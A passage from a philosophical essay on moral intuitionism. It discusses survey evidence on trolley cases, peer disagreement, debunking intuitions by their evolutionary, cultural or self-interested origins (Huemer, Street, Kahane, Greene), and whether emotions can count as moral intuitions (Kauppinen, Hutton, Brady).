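Approval varied a lot between countries and was much higher in the United States than in China or Japan. It was also higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations of 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge. The researchers argue that people distrust someone who would sacrifice a person for the greater good, and that losing trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If so, people in the same country are under the same social pressure, and a large national majority may not be much better evidence than a small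 one.

The participants were volunteers, and the researchers estimate that about a third were young, college-educated men. This may help explain why half the participants would push the man, when everyone Thomson asked rejected doing so. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so approval is not limited to people who visit such websites.

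Joshua Knobe has argued that intuitions in general vary surprisingly little between groups. In a 2023 reply, Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery compiled a chart of experiments that appear to show differences by religion, age, gender, social class and other categories. Bedke's point that people may be reporting beliefs instead of intuitions applies to these experiments, but it also makes agreement in surveys, including agreement about the order of the trolley cases, uncertain evidence that people share intuitions.

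### What are they disagreeing about?

Sidgwick's argument applies to a claim only if one person affirms it and another denies it. In Bedke's example, two people disagree about whether it is permissible to boil lobsters alive because one thinks that lobsters feel pain and the other thinks they don't. Both may accept that pain is bad and that it is wrong, other things being equal, to inflict it on a creature that doesn't deserve it. Their disagreement is a matter more for biology than for philosophy, and it gives neither of them a reason to doubt these moral claims.

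People may also agree about which considerations count but disagree about how much each one counts. On the footbridge, both sides can accept that saving five people counts in favour of pushing the man and that killing him counts against it. Since Ross never claimed that the weights of duties are self-evident, the survey's footbridge results are little evidence against his principles.

The reply that thoughtful people share the same principles and differ only over their weight does not cover every disagreement. Moore and Ross disagreed about whether promises matter in themselves, not just about how much they matter. And people who agree on the principles will still disagree about what to do in the footbridge case if they cannot settle how much each consideration weighs.

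People may also have the same intuitions but draw different conclusions from them. As Bedke points out, two people could start with the same intuitions about cases and end up as a consequentialist and a deontologist. There is a hint of this in the survey, where 532 philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism but only 382 would push the man, so at least 150 of the consequentialists did not choose to push him. Some may have thought that pushing people off bridges has bad consequences in the long run, and some accepted another theory as well, but others probably felt the pull of the intuition against pushing. If Ruth learns that the promise seems binding to Tom too, and that he denies it is binding only because of his theory, his intuition is evidence for her view. She then needs to assess his theory by argument.

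### Thermometers, wine and eyesight

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks disagreement undermines intuitions more generally. He compares relying on an intuition that varies between people to taking one thermometer at random from a box of a hundred, knowing that some of them are unreliable. A person should not trust that thermometer's reading without some way of checking it.

Sinnott-Armstrong later used an example about wine instead of thermometers, as Hermann (2017) explains in *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*. If 60% of the wine sold in California comes from California, someone who buys a glass there and knows nothing else about it should think it 60% likely to be Californian. If they learn that it came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian, they should lower that estimate. If they taste it and it seems Californian to them, that should not change their estimate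 unless they are an experienced taster.

Sinnott-Armstrong applies the same reasoning to moral beliefs. He argues that disagreement, framing effects and other evidence show that a large share of moral beliefs are false. An informed adult should therefore think that any particular moral belief has a large chance of being false, unless they have reason to put it in a more reliable group. If they do, the belief's justification depends on that reason, so the belief is not justified without inference.

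Hermann objects that the experiments show at most what can interfere with moral judgment, not how often moral beliefs are false. This is a good objection to a general error rate, but disagreement sets a minimum error rate for some questions, such as the 28% for the footbridge case. Those figures come from cases that philosophers chose because people find them difficult, so it would be a mistake to apply them to the belief that torturing people for amusement is wrong. Hermann also finds it odd to think of people as assigning probabilities to their moral beliefs. This seems less important, since Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is about what would be reasonable, whether or not people do it.

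Bedke thinks the box of thermometers exaggerates the problem. He compares moral disagreement to disagreement about how things look. A person can sometimes still be justified in believing her eyes when others say that something looks different to them. If a bus looks red to Ruth in good light and green to the man beside her, she can reasonably keep believing it is red and suspect that he is colour-blind.

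The comparison works because Ruth knows that most people see colours well and that colour-blindness is fairly common among men. She knows much less about why some people would push the man off the footbridge, or which side has the defect. So Bedke's answer protects intuitions that very few people reject, but the box of thermometers is a better comparison for questions that divide thoughtful people. In *Ethics makes strange bedfellows*, Bedke (2013) argues that the real trouble is the assumption that intuitions are evidence of moral facts that exist independently of what anyone thinks. He recommends quasi-realism, which treats moral judgments as expressions of attitude that people can still call true or false. Most intuitionists would not accept this.

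Besong's *Moral Intuitionism and Disagreement* describes Mark and Shirley, who measure the same pail of water at the same time with nearly identical thermometers. His reads 50 degrees Fahrenheit and hers reads 70, and they know nothing more about either thermometer. Both should stop believing their own reading until they find out which thermometer is faulty. Besong contrasts them with Donna and Larry, equally competent scientists who interpret a complicated set of data differently. It is less clear what Donna and Larry should do, because each relies on a long series of expert judgments that the other cannot easily examine or weigh.

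Besong then argues that moral intuitions are more like thermometer readings. On Huemer's view, all that justifies an intuitive belief is that the claim seems true. So if Ruth's intuition that the promise binds is as clear as Tom's that it doesn't, their beliefs have equal support. Once they know this and have no other reason to prefer either side, both beliefs lose their justification. Besong thinks such disagreements are common, at least in societies with many different moral views, so on Huemer's view we would lose much of our moral knowledge. He finds this implausible and concludes that Huemer's view is false.

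A sceptic could accept the argument and conclude instead that people have less moral knowledge than they thought. Huemer could answer that Ruth often does have other evidence. For example, she may notice that Tom still feels bound by promises to people who have moved abroad and will never find out whether he kept them. If his view of the dead conflicts with this, she has a reason to think he is the one who is mistaken. But Tom may find similar conflicts among her beliefs, and then neither has an advantage.

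### May people trust themselves more than others?

According to Bedke, Audi and the philosopher David Enoch also reply that if someone doesn't share an intuition, this may be some evidence that they are not a peer. Suppose two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. Both should check the sum. But if one friend confidently announced that each of them owed more than the whole bill, the other would conclude that he was drunk or joking. Similarly, few people who think women should have the same rights as men would become neutral after meeting a clever man who disagreed.

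Probability theory supports this reply in extreme cases. Suppose Ruth has good grounds for being 99.9% sure that it is wrong to torture people for amusement. If someone who is usually right 80% of the time denies it, she should still be about 99.6% sure, and she may want to trust his moral judgment less. But the calculation assumes she was entitled to be 99.9% sure before he spoke. She was not entitled to that confidence if her only ground is that the claim strikes her as true and her intuitions are right just 80% of the time.

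Ralph Wedgwood goes further and argues that it is rational for a person to have a basic trust in her own intuitions that she does not have in other people's. His reason is that her own intuition can lead her directly to a belief, whereas someone else's can influence her only through her belief that the other person has it. Wedgwood would therefore deny that Ruth and Tom ever start from an equal position.

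This is partly right, since nobody can judge anything without relying on their own mind at some point. But once Ruth knows what seems true to Tom, she has that as evidence like any other, and it is hard to see why how she learned it should make it weaker. Mark reads his own thermometer directly and learns of Shirley's reading only because she tells him, but that difference gives him no reason to think the water is at 50 degrees.

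*Moral intuitionism, disagreement, and the prudent conscience*, a Purdue University dissertation, suggests that whether disagreement defeats a moral belief can depend on prudence. A prudent person may keep a disputed belief unless she has reason to think that the other person is about as prudent as she is, or more so. It is good for a less prudent person to give way, because this removes badly formed beliefs. This view is better than letting everyone trust their own intuitions, but imprudent people often think they are prudent, so they may not give way when they should.

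All these replies are open to abuse. A slave-owner can decide that abolitionists are not his peers because they disagree with him about slavery, and so trust his own intuitions over theirs. To prevent this, a person should judge whether someone is a peer mainly by matters that are not in dispute between them. The slave-owner would have to ask whether the abolitionist is informed, careful and honest, and whether the two of them agree about promises, theft and the duties of parents. If so, he can't reasonably dismiss the abolitionist as a bad moral judge. He should also consider that his own intuition may be biased, since he profits from slavery and the abolitionist does not.

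## When should an intuition be discounted because of its origin?

A slave-owner who profits from slavery has a reason to distrust his own view of it, whatever abolitionists think. Huemer argues that, for reasons of this kind, intuitionists should ask where their intuitions probably came from and give less weight to those with a suspect source. Ross thought that ethics should keep most ordinary convictions, but Huemer expects this method to overturn many of them.

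An intuition's origin is a reason to discount it if that origin would tend to produce the intuition whether or not it was true. An evolutionary origin is not enough by itself, since eyesight also evolved and people don't distrust it for that reason. As Huemer explains, seeing a tiger helps a person survive because there usually is a tiger there. But feeling obliged to feed their children helps people spread their genes whether or not the obligation exists.

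### Self-interest, culture and evolution

Huemer thinks that people can often recognise a bias because it pushes their intuitions in a particular direction.

We would expect self-interest to make people favour themselves, their own habits and anything that benefits them. The philosopher Peter Singer compares two ways of letting a child die. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes clean and get to a lecture on time, but few think it seriously wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a starving child abroad. The second intuition saves the people who have it a lot of money, so they might well have it even if it were false. Self-interest can also bias people towards accepting a duty to help, since a poor person gains if others accept one.

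We would expect culture to make people favour their own society's practices. Many people in monogamous countries think polygamy is wrong, even when everyone involved consents. Huemer cites a catalogue that lists 1,045 societies with at least occasional polygamy and only 186 that are strictly monogamous. He admits that a society's practices do not directly show what its members find intuitive, though he doubts that people would keep up a practice that struck them as wrong.

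We would expect evolution to make people favour whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce, such as caring more for their own children than for strangers. Street (2006) suggests in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that if people had evolved to be more like lions, men would often feel called on to kill children who were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them. In her view, natural selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than moral judgments themselves. These tendencies then influenced the judgments that people reach through culture and reflection. She admits that this account is speculative but considers its outline fairly secure.

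Huemer adds strong emotion as another source of bias, but some intuitionists think that emotions can also reveal moral truths.

### Why a suspect origin does not prove the opposite

Suppose a woman finds incest wrong even between consenting adults, and then learns that evolution or her upbringing probably gave her this intuition. Huemer says this discovery is an undercutting defeater, not a rebutting one. It gives her a reason not to rely on the intuition, but no evidence that incest is permissible. An intuitionist who thinks that moral conclusions never follow from purely non-moral premises must agree, because facts about genes and customs are non-moral.

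Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, uses the example of cult members who disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great. They should not go back to arguing about why he is great, as if the discovery had left all their views equally good.

Huemer goes further when he suggests rejecting almost all of conventional sexual morality. Discounting the intuition against polygamy does not by itself show that polygamy is permissible. He also has to assume that what consenting adults do is permissible unless there is a good reason against it. Many people would grant this, but it is another moral intuition, and one especially popular in modern liberal societies.

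Discounting an intuition means no longer treating it as evidence, but the intuition may not go away. Clavien and FitzGerald, in *The evolution of moral intuitions and their feeling of rightness*, describe a Canadian visiting Spain who knows that she need not tip but still feels that she should. She can discount this feeling and still feel guilty about the waiter.

### Huemer's four rules

Huemer proposes four rules for screening intuitions:

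1. Look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and do not put great weight on any single one.
2. Avoid intuitions that few people share, that are specific to one's own culture, or that favour the practices of one's own society over those of others.
3. Distrust intuitions in favour of behaviour that would have helped people to reproduce, especially if they do not fit with other intuitions.
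4. Distrust intuitions that favour oneself over other people.

The slave-owner's intuition fails the last rule, and it also fails the second because it favours a practice of his own society. Unfortunately, the second rule also casts some doubt on the modern conviction that slavery is wrong. Many societies have accepted slavery, so a person who condemns it today also favours their own society's practices over those of others.

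The first rule has to separate the conviction of slavery's critics from the slave-owner's. The conviction that slavery is wrong fits with the intuitions that suffering is bad and that nobody's interests matter less merely because of who they are. The slave-owner would have to reconcile his conviction with his horror at the idea of somebody enslaving his own children. Slavery's critics plausibly do much better in this comparison. But then the justification for their conviction depends partly on how well it fits with other intuitions, not only on how evident it seems.

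### Contaminated tools

Street argues that comparing intuitions with each other cannot correct a bias that affects nearly all of them. If natural selection has nothing to do with moral truth, she argues, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for it to have led people to true values. Reflection doesn't solve the problem, in her view, because people always judge some values by means of others, which natural selection also shaped. She compares this to sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

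Street argues against moral realism, the view that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist could say that natural selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. People who felt they should help those who had helped them did well because the feeling led them to cooperate, much as people do well because they pull their hands away from hot surfaces. This explanation works whether or not they really should help. She concludes that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, not that nobody knows anything about morality.

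Huemer, a realist, answers with a story about a robbery. A detective interviews six witnesses separately. Two say the getaway car's number plate was X78 41A, and the other four each give a different number. At least four of the six must be wrong, yet the detective can be confident that the number was X78 41A. Similarly, Huemer says, even if only a third of our intuitions were accurate, we could pick them out because they would fit together, while the mistaken ones mostly wouldn't fit with them or with each other.

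Huemer puts the chance that two of six witnesses would guess the same wrong number at about one in 145 million. If each of the six characters can be any letter or digit, there are 36⁶ possible numbers, or about 2.18 billion. Six witnesses make fifteen pairs, and 2.18 billion divided by fifteen is about 145 million.

Moral questions often have only two answers, such as "wrong" and "permissible", so agreement on one of them is much weaker evidence. Two people answering at random would have to agree on about 31 separate yes-or-no questions to match the odds against two witnesses guessing the same number. The argument therefore needs many intuitions, as Huemer's first rule requires.

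It also needs the errors to be independent. If a splash of mud made a 3 on the plate look like an 8, several witnesses might report the same wrong number. Evolution could have a similar effect. The intuitions that people should favour their own children, their own country and their own species fit together well, and Huemer suspects all of them of having an evolutionary origin. The largest coherent group of intuitions might therefore result from a single bias. His first rule is safe only if people have already used the other three to remove such intuitions.

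Huemer's second answer to Street is that evidence against an intuition need not come from another intuition. A detective could learn that one witness is short-sighted without knowing anything about the car the witnesses describe. Similarly, facts about evolution or self-interest can show which intuitions to set aside. This is a good answer as long as some intuitions have other origins, so Huemer has to say which ones do.

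### Formal intuitions

Huemer thinks abstract intuitions are generally less open to bias than verdicts on particular cases. People feel less strongly about them, and our distant ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning. Culture is also less likely to determine them. Every society has rules about who may marry whom, but it is hard to say what general theory of rights a society accepts, if it accepts one at all.

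He admits the danger of overgeneralisation, which is the mistake in the claim about causes that the two gunmen disprove. He thinks that principles of middling generality, such as that adultery is wrong, are specific enough for culture and emotion to affect them and general enough to have exceptions that nobody has thought of.

The intuitions open to doubt because of their origin seem to include Ross's principles about promises and gratitude. Calling these principles prima facie duties allows for exceptions but does not address bias from their origin. Street thinks evolution can explain why people believe they have a reason to return favours, a belief very close to Ross's duty of gratitude.

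Huemer has most confidence in formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without calling anything in particular good or bad. One example is that "better than" is transitive, so if one holiday is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. Another is that two things alike in every non-moral respect are alike morally. These intuitions are hard to explain by emotion, culture or self-interest, and he thinks people can see why they have to be true.

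Some philosophers dispute even the transitivity of "better than". Stuart Rachels imagines a year of the most intense ecstasy, then two years of slightly less intense pleasure, then four years of pleasure slightly less intense than that, and so on. Most people think each stage is better than the one before, because it lasts twice as long and is almost as pleasant. After twenty steps the pleasure lasts for more than a million years, and eventually it becomes barely noticeable. If "better than" is transitive, this last stage must be better than the year of ecstasy, but most people do not think it is. Larry Temkin also denies that "better than" has to be transitive, arguing that the considerations that matter can depend on which outcomes people are comparing.

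Huemer replies that people find Rachels's case paradoxical, whereas they simply accept the case of the gunmen and give up the claim about causes. He takes this as a sign that they understand something about the nature of "better than" and have not just generalised from typical examples. But the truth schema also leads to a paradox, and Bealer gave it up although it still seemed true to him. So an intuition can be false even if people are very reluctant to abandon it.

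Formal intuitions can have surprising consequences. Suppose someone can do either or both of two acts that affect only Ann and Ben. The first takes 1 unit of well-being from Ann and gives Ben 2. The second takes 1 from Ben and gives Ann 2. Many deontologists think it is wrong to harm one person in certain ways to give another a slightly greater benefit, so they might consider each act wrong. But doing both leaves Ann and Ben each better off by 1, which hardly seems wrong. Judging each act wrong but not the two together conflicts with another of Huemer's formal principles, that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both.

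The principle may itself overgeneralise. Two drugs might each be poisonous alone but cure a disease when taken together. A doctor would then be wrong to give either one by itself, but not to give both. Huemer also states a more careful version, which requires the second act to be wrong given that the person does the first. The drugs are no exception to this version, since the second drug is harmless once the patient has taken the first. But a deontologist can then say that in Ben's case, too, the second act is not wrong once the first has given him 2 units. Huemer mentions this reply and does not claim to have refuted it.

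### Does impartial benevolence escape?

Sidgwick could not decide between his axiom of benevolence and the conviction that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that evolution gives us a reason to prefer benevolence. Natural selection would favour concern for oneself, one's relatives and the people one cooperates with, but not equal concern for strangers, so they think people who accept benevolence probably do so because of reason. Reason helps us survive, and it could also lead us to moral truths that do not themselves help us survive.

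Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a later paper with the same title, maintains that egoism can also escape being discounted for its origin, because evolution should favour concern for relatives, not pure selfishness. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would give up his life for two brothers or eight cousins, but not for one brother. These are the break-even numbers because a person shares, on average, half of their genes with a brother and an eighth with a first cousin. Egoism includes no such rule for weighing relatives' lives against one's own.

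Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) reply to an earlier version of this objection in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*. They grant that evolution would not produce exactly egoism, but point out that looking after oneself usually helps to spread one's genes, while making sacrifices for strangers usually does not. This is a fair reason to suspect egoism more than benevolence, and they claim only that their argument is "persuasive but not decisive".

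Kahane thinks the argument defeats itself. The axiom of benevolence tells people to give equal weight to everyone's good, but it doesn't tell them what is good for anyone. Utilitarians add that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Evolution explains these beliefs at least as easily as it explains favouring one's own children, since, as Street remarks, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief in favouring one's own children, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. Benevolence might then have to rely on a belief about the good life that evolution does not explain, such as the belief that a good life consists in ascetic contemplation.

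De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that reason separately confirms that pain is bad. But parents can say that reason also confirms their special duty to their children, and Kahane sees no way to accept the first reply but reject the second.

A better defence may be that people in pain can tell directly that it is bad. Kahane answers that they can tell what pain feels like, but that evolution may still explain why they believe it is bad. This reply seems less convincing than his main argument, because it is hard to separate how agony feels from its being bad for the person who feels it. Pain at least differs in this way from duties to one's children, since nobody discovers such a duty just by having a sensation. But as Kahane says, if this defence works, the belief that pain is bad comes from a different source than the general capacity for reason on which de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely.

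Crisp has since moved somewhat closer to their view, though more because of reflection than evolution. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants waste happiness for no reason and another whose inhabitants care about everyone's good equally. He now thinks the first group's rationality is more open to doubt than the second's. But he believes that disagreement among philosophers requires him to suspend judgment.

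### Does every intuition need confirmation?

Sinnott-Armstrong would not let any intuitions through Huemer's filter without confirmation. He lists five circumstances in which a moral belief needs it:

- the person is partial;
- other people disagree, and the person has no reason to prefer their own judgment;
- emotion is clouding the person's judgment;
- the circumstances are likely to produce an illusion;
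- the belief has an unreliable or disreputable source.

People form many of their moral beliefs in such circumstances. This is part of his argument that informed adults need a reason to think a particular moral belief is one of the more reliable ones, which would make the belief's justification inferential. By "informed" he means aware of the evidence of error, which excludes children and, in his example, medieval peasants.

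This threatens Huemer's method in particular, because a person who has applied the four rules has the sort of reason that Sinnott-Armstrong demands. In *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, Ballantyne and Thurow reply that the argument depends on a dubious assumption about how defeat works. Suppose a woman hears that some bathroom scales of the make she owns are faulty. She should not trust hers until she has checked the serial number. But once she learns that hers are not among the faulty ones, her evidence of her weight is still the reading, because the serial number has nothing to do with how heavy she is.

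The same goes for someone who rules out self-interest as the source of an intuition. But the reply does not cover the part of Huemer's method that involves trusting an intuition more because it fits with many others. Those others do support it, and this extra support is inferential. Huemer can accept that, since he thinks coherence among intuitions only adds to the justification they already have.

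### Can the filter work without other moral intuitions?

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions* describes Joshua Greene's bolder argument for discounting intuitions because of their origin. He argues that deontological intuitions, such as the one against pushing the man off the footbridge, come from an emotional response to harm that is "up-close and personal". He considers this response a "contingent, nonmoral feature of our evolutionary history", and therefore not a guide to what is right.

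The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that psychology contributes little to arguments like this. Experiments may show that people respond to whether a harm is close and personal. But to conclude that this response is a mistake, Greene also needs the claim that these features make no moral difference. Experiments cannot show that, so he relies on a moral intuition about what is relevant.

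Huemer makes the same point about Singer, who thinks a child's distance from us is irrelevant to our duty to save them, and about Peter Unger, who suspects that people help the drowning child mainly because the child's suffering is more conspicuous. A sceptic can point out that three intuitions conflict here: that it is seriously wrong to leave the child in the pond, that it is not seriously wrong to give nothing to charity, and that conspicuousness does not matter. Singer and Unger give up the second, but the conflict does not show which one to give up.

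Huemer's rules rely partly on a moral assumption, even though whether someone profits from a belief is not a moral question. To treat self-interest and evolution as biases, he has to assume that they do not lead people towards the moral truth. But an egoist thinks that people ought to do whatever benefits them, so he could say that self-interest leads him to the moral truth. A parent could similarly say that evolution happened to make people care most for their own children, which is what they ought to do.

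The filter can still be useful, because some of these assumptions are much less controversial than others. Almost everybody agrees that the order in which a person reads two stories doesn't affect what is right in them, so an intuition that depends on the order is suspect whatever one's moral theory. But deontologists think the way the man on the footbridge dies is relevant, because the bystander would be using the man's body to stop the trolley, so Greene's argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

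People also tend to be inconsistent about which intuitions they discount because of their origin. Clavien and FitzGerald imagine Sabrina, who opposes immigration, and Aaron, who thinks it wrong to ignore the suffering of people who want to immigrate. Sabrina dismisses Aaron's intuition because he grew up in a left-wing family. She knows her own comes from a conservative family but feels lucky to have grown up with the right values. Philosophers may do this too. Kahane notices that their opinions about which moral beliefs evolution can explain away tend to match the moral views they already held.

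One remedy is to apply the same rule to both sides of a dispute, and to choose rules that one would accept before knowing whom they favour. Sabrina would have to discount intuitions that come from her own upbringing as much as those that come from Aaron's, so neither would have an advantage. The slave-owner would do worse because he has a stake in the answer. He would not let a judge decide a land dispute if the judge stood to inherit the land, and he has no better claim to judge whether he may own the people who work his land.

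## Can an emotion be a genuine moral intuition?

Huemer lists strong emotion among the things that can distort an intuition. Some philosophers think instead that certain emotions are intuitions, so a person's indignation at an act can be her intuition that it is unjust.

Richard Price argued against an early version of this idea. He accepted that people get all their simple ideas by immediate perception, through the senses or the understanding, and he thought the idea of right was simple. If right and wrong were only feelings that actions cause in us, the senses would supply the idea. But people have no sensation of rightness as they have of warmth, so Price concluded that they see what is right with the understanding. As Bedke explains, he allowed that feelings may accompany this insight, but only as its consequence. On this view, a woman who watches an official take a bribe feels indignant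 because she sees that it is wrong, and she could see this just as well if she felt nothing.

Introspection does not settle whether Price had the order right, because the indignation and the verdict often come at the same moment.

### Judgments, perceptions or appearances

The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser agrees with Price that there are moral truths to discover, but she rejects his separation of feeling from judgment. In *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011), she treats moral emotions as felt value judgments that give people access to moral truth. On this view, the woman's indignation is her judgment that the bribe is wrong.

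Emotions can persist against a person's judgment. A passenger may be afraid of flying while believing it is safe, much as the Müller-Lyer illusion persists after someone has measured the lines. Christine Tappolet compares emotions with perceptions. On her view, the passenger's fear represents the flight as something to be afraid of, without being a judgment that it is.

Antti Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, also holds that emotions represent things without being judgments. He accepts Huemer's definition of an intuition, and argues that when someone thinks about the bribe and feels indignant, her indignation is the seeming that Huemer describes. It presents the act as unjust, and so gives her some justification for believing that it is, as other appearances would. He does not call this perception, because he thinks values do not cause emotions in the way that a red wall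 causes someone to see red.

None of this requires morality to consist of feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* treats the claim that moral justification rests on sentiments as logically independent of claims about what moral facts are.

### Kauppinen's case from feeling and motivation

Kauppinen thinks that moral intuitions differ from intuitions about logic partly in how they feel. It seems true that Q follows from P and "if P then Q", but the thought doesn't move people. When Kauppinen read about torture in Holocaust literature as a teenager, its wrongness gripped him. Moral intuitions also feel different from one another. Adam Smith observed that horror at cruelty feels nothing like contempt for mean-spiritedness.

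The second difference is that moral intuitions can move people to act. Kauppinen believes giving money to street beggars does them more harm than good. Yet when he sees a weather-worn face in the rain, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give this time, and he feels a pull to do it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to report Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to and lies to protect him.

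Kauppinen argues from these cases roughly as follows:

1. Moral intuitions can move people to act by themselves.
2. A state that only represents how things are cannot do that. (This is David Hume's theory of motivation.)
3. So moral intuitions are not purely intellectual states.
4. But they can be accurate or inaccurate, so they are not mere desires either.
5. Emotions can both represent things and move people, so the best explanation is that moral intuitions are emotions.

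Price's followers can reject the second step and say that seeing that an act is wrong is enough to move someone. They can also reject the first. Perhaps Kauppinen has an intellectual intuition that he ought to give, and his sympathy for the beggar is what moves him. Kauppinen answers that the feeling cannot be separated so easily from what it presents. When someone grieves for her grandfather, her grief is how his death appears to her as a loss, not a cold thought about a loss accompanied by unpleasant sensations. That seems right about grief, but it is less obvious that every moral intuition works this way.

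Kauppinen also has to separate moral emotions from other emotions. He says he resents people who drive slowly in good weather, but he does not expect anyone else to share this resentment. When a driver cuts in front of him, he does expect others to blame the driver, and would think worse of them if they didn't. He thinks this expectation makes an emotion moral.

### Fred, Barney and Wilma

In *Moral Experience*, Hutton (2022) argues that when experience changes someone's moral views directly, the experience consists of emotion. He takes no position on what emotions are.

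Hutton's first example comes from the philosopher Richard Werner. Fred is a utilitarian who has thought carefully about slavery and believes that great enough benefits could occasionally justify it. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television drama about slavery, decides that slavery is simply wrong, and gives up utilitarianism. Hutton adds two people who start with the same opinions. Barney understands what the characters in the drama think and feel, but he lacks the normal ability to share other people's emotions, so he watches unmoved and probably keeps his theory. Wilma reads the novel instead, so she neither sees nor hears the events. It moves her as the drama moved Fred, and she changes her mind too.

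In these cases the moral experience comes and goes with the emotion, whether or not the person perceives anything. Hutton thinks the simplest conclusion is that the experience is the emotion. A critic could say that the emotion produces a separate moral perception or intuition, but Hutton thinks this extra state would have no further role.

Much of the argument depends on what imaginary people would do, although there is some evidence about Barney, since people with his condition tend to make moral judgments by applying rules they have learned. Fred is harder to interpret. Nicholas Sturgeon suggests that Fred had unconsciously accepted principles that conflict with utilitarianism, and that his change of mind resolves the conflict. Hutton replies that it is uncharitable to accuse everyone who changes their moral views of having contradicted themselves. This reply is weak, since even Sidgwick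 found a contradiction among his own convictions after years of looking.

Hutton's argument also does not show that Fred's new belief is justified. The 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* presented the Ku Klux Klan as heroes and may have moved some viewers as deeply as *Roots* moved Fred.

Hutton mentions a further difficulty raised by Kant. If Fred learned from an emotional experience that slavery is wrong, it is unclear how he could know that it had to be wrong. Hutton suggests comparing this with the way scientists learn laws of nature from experience. That comparison would suit philosophers who, like Fine, deny that moral principles are necessary in the strictest sense, but it would not satisfy Price.

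### Do emotions need reasons of their own?

The philosopher Michael Brady concludes that emotions do not justify beliefs in the way that perceptions do, because people ask someone why she is angry, and may tell her that she has no reason to be, but nobody asks for her reason when a wall looks red to her.

Suppose Nadia is angry with her manager because he mimicked a colleague's stammer. The mimicry is what supports her belief that he behaved badly. On Brady's view, her anger is useful mainly because it keeps her attention on the incident and makes her look for reasons. Once she has found them, the anger adds no support for her belief.

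In *Intuition, Perception and Emotion*, Cowan (2012) defended the emotional view against recent objections but still saw "question marks" over whether emotions justify ethical beliefs. In later work that Hutton describes, Cowan argued that an emotion can depend on other information and still add justification of its own. Intuitionists have a reason to take this seriously, because the mimicry is a non-moral fact and most of them think something has to connect it with wrongness. Nadia's anger might make that connection.

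Brady's observation also applies to intuitions without emotion. If someone says that the surgeon may not cut up the young man, we naturally ask why and expect the answer to mention some feature of the case. But Brady is right that the importance of an emotion should change as a person reflects. Nadia's anger matters most while she is still working out what bothered her. If she can see calmly that mocking a stammer is cruel, she no longer needs her anger as evidence. If she thinks about the incident for an hour and finds nothing wrong with it, she should suspect her anger.

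Hutton has since argued in *Emotion-enriched moral perception* that emotions may alter perception itself, so that the mimicry would look cruel to Nadia. He accepts that such a perception can justify a belief only if the emotion behind it is sound. This condition helps with cases like Siegel's, where Jill's baseless belief that Jack is angry makes his face look angry to her.

### Intuitions without feeling

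Most people can consider whether "better than" is transitive without feeling any emotion. Kauppinen grants that formal intuitions, such as the intuition that it is transitive, are not emotions. They concern the logic of comparison, and even someone who thought that nothing was good or bad could accept them. His theory covers only substantive intuitions, which are about what is right, wrong, good or bad.

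Many moral intuitions seem unemotional. Few readers feel much when Ross tells them that a promise is a reason to keep it. Kauppinen says that a settled disposition to disapprove can show itself as what Hume called a calm passion, which a person barely feels, or as a mere attraction to a belief. He suggests that after reading the footbridge case 468 times, he may feel nothing. He would then have lost the intuition that pushing the man is wrong, though he might still be drawn to believe it.

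Hutton considers Mr Jaded, a teacher who has dealt with so much rudeness that he spots it at once and no longer minds. Perhaps Mr Jaded has emotions that he does not notice. Psychologists have shown people emotional pictures for about 25 milliseconds, too briefly for them to be aware of the pictures. The participants often reported no feelings, but their bodies reacted and their estimates of what a drink was worth changed. Alternatively, Mr Jaded may be comparing his current pupils with earlier ones who did make him angry, in which case he is inferring that his current pupils are rude.

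These explanations are possible, and Hutton points out that researchers could measure a real Mr Jaded's bodily reactions. But an emotion that a person cannot feel is hard to distinguish from an intellectual seeming, especially if the argument for emotional intuitions began with how strongly people feel them. Kauppinen also offers a more modest view, that only some moral intuitions are emotions. He suspects that intuitions about particular cases are the most likely to be emotional and that those about general principles may be intellectual. This fits the examples better, and it would allow intuitions of Price's principles to be intellectual.

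### Which emotions deserve trust?

An emotion fits its object if the object has the feature the emotion presents it as having. In *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, Hutton explains that anger fits if the deed was an offence, admiration if its object is excellent, and guilt if the person feeling it is to blame for a wrong. Fit matters, but nobody can use it as a test. To find out whether her anger fits, Nadia would first have to know whether the manager committed an offence, which is what the anger was supposed to reveal.

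It is easier to check whether an emotion is sensitive to reasons. If Nadia learns that the manager has a stammer himself and was not mimicking anyone, her anger should fade. If her anger persists, it was probably not a response to what he did.

Another possible test is whether the emotion comes from a settled character. Confucius said that at seventy he could follow his heart's desires "without overstepping the bounds of propriety". Hutton uses the word "sage" for a person whose ethical emotions are always fitting, and he doubts that it is wise to assume any exist. A settled character protects against passing moods, such as the irritability from a hangover or a neighbour's lawnmower that makes people angry at innocent remarks. But someone with a settled character may still have had a bad upbringing. A man raised in a homophobic society, for example, may feel angry all his life whenever he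 sees two men kissing.

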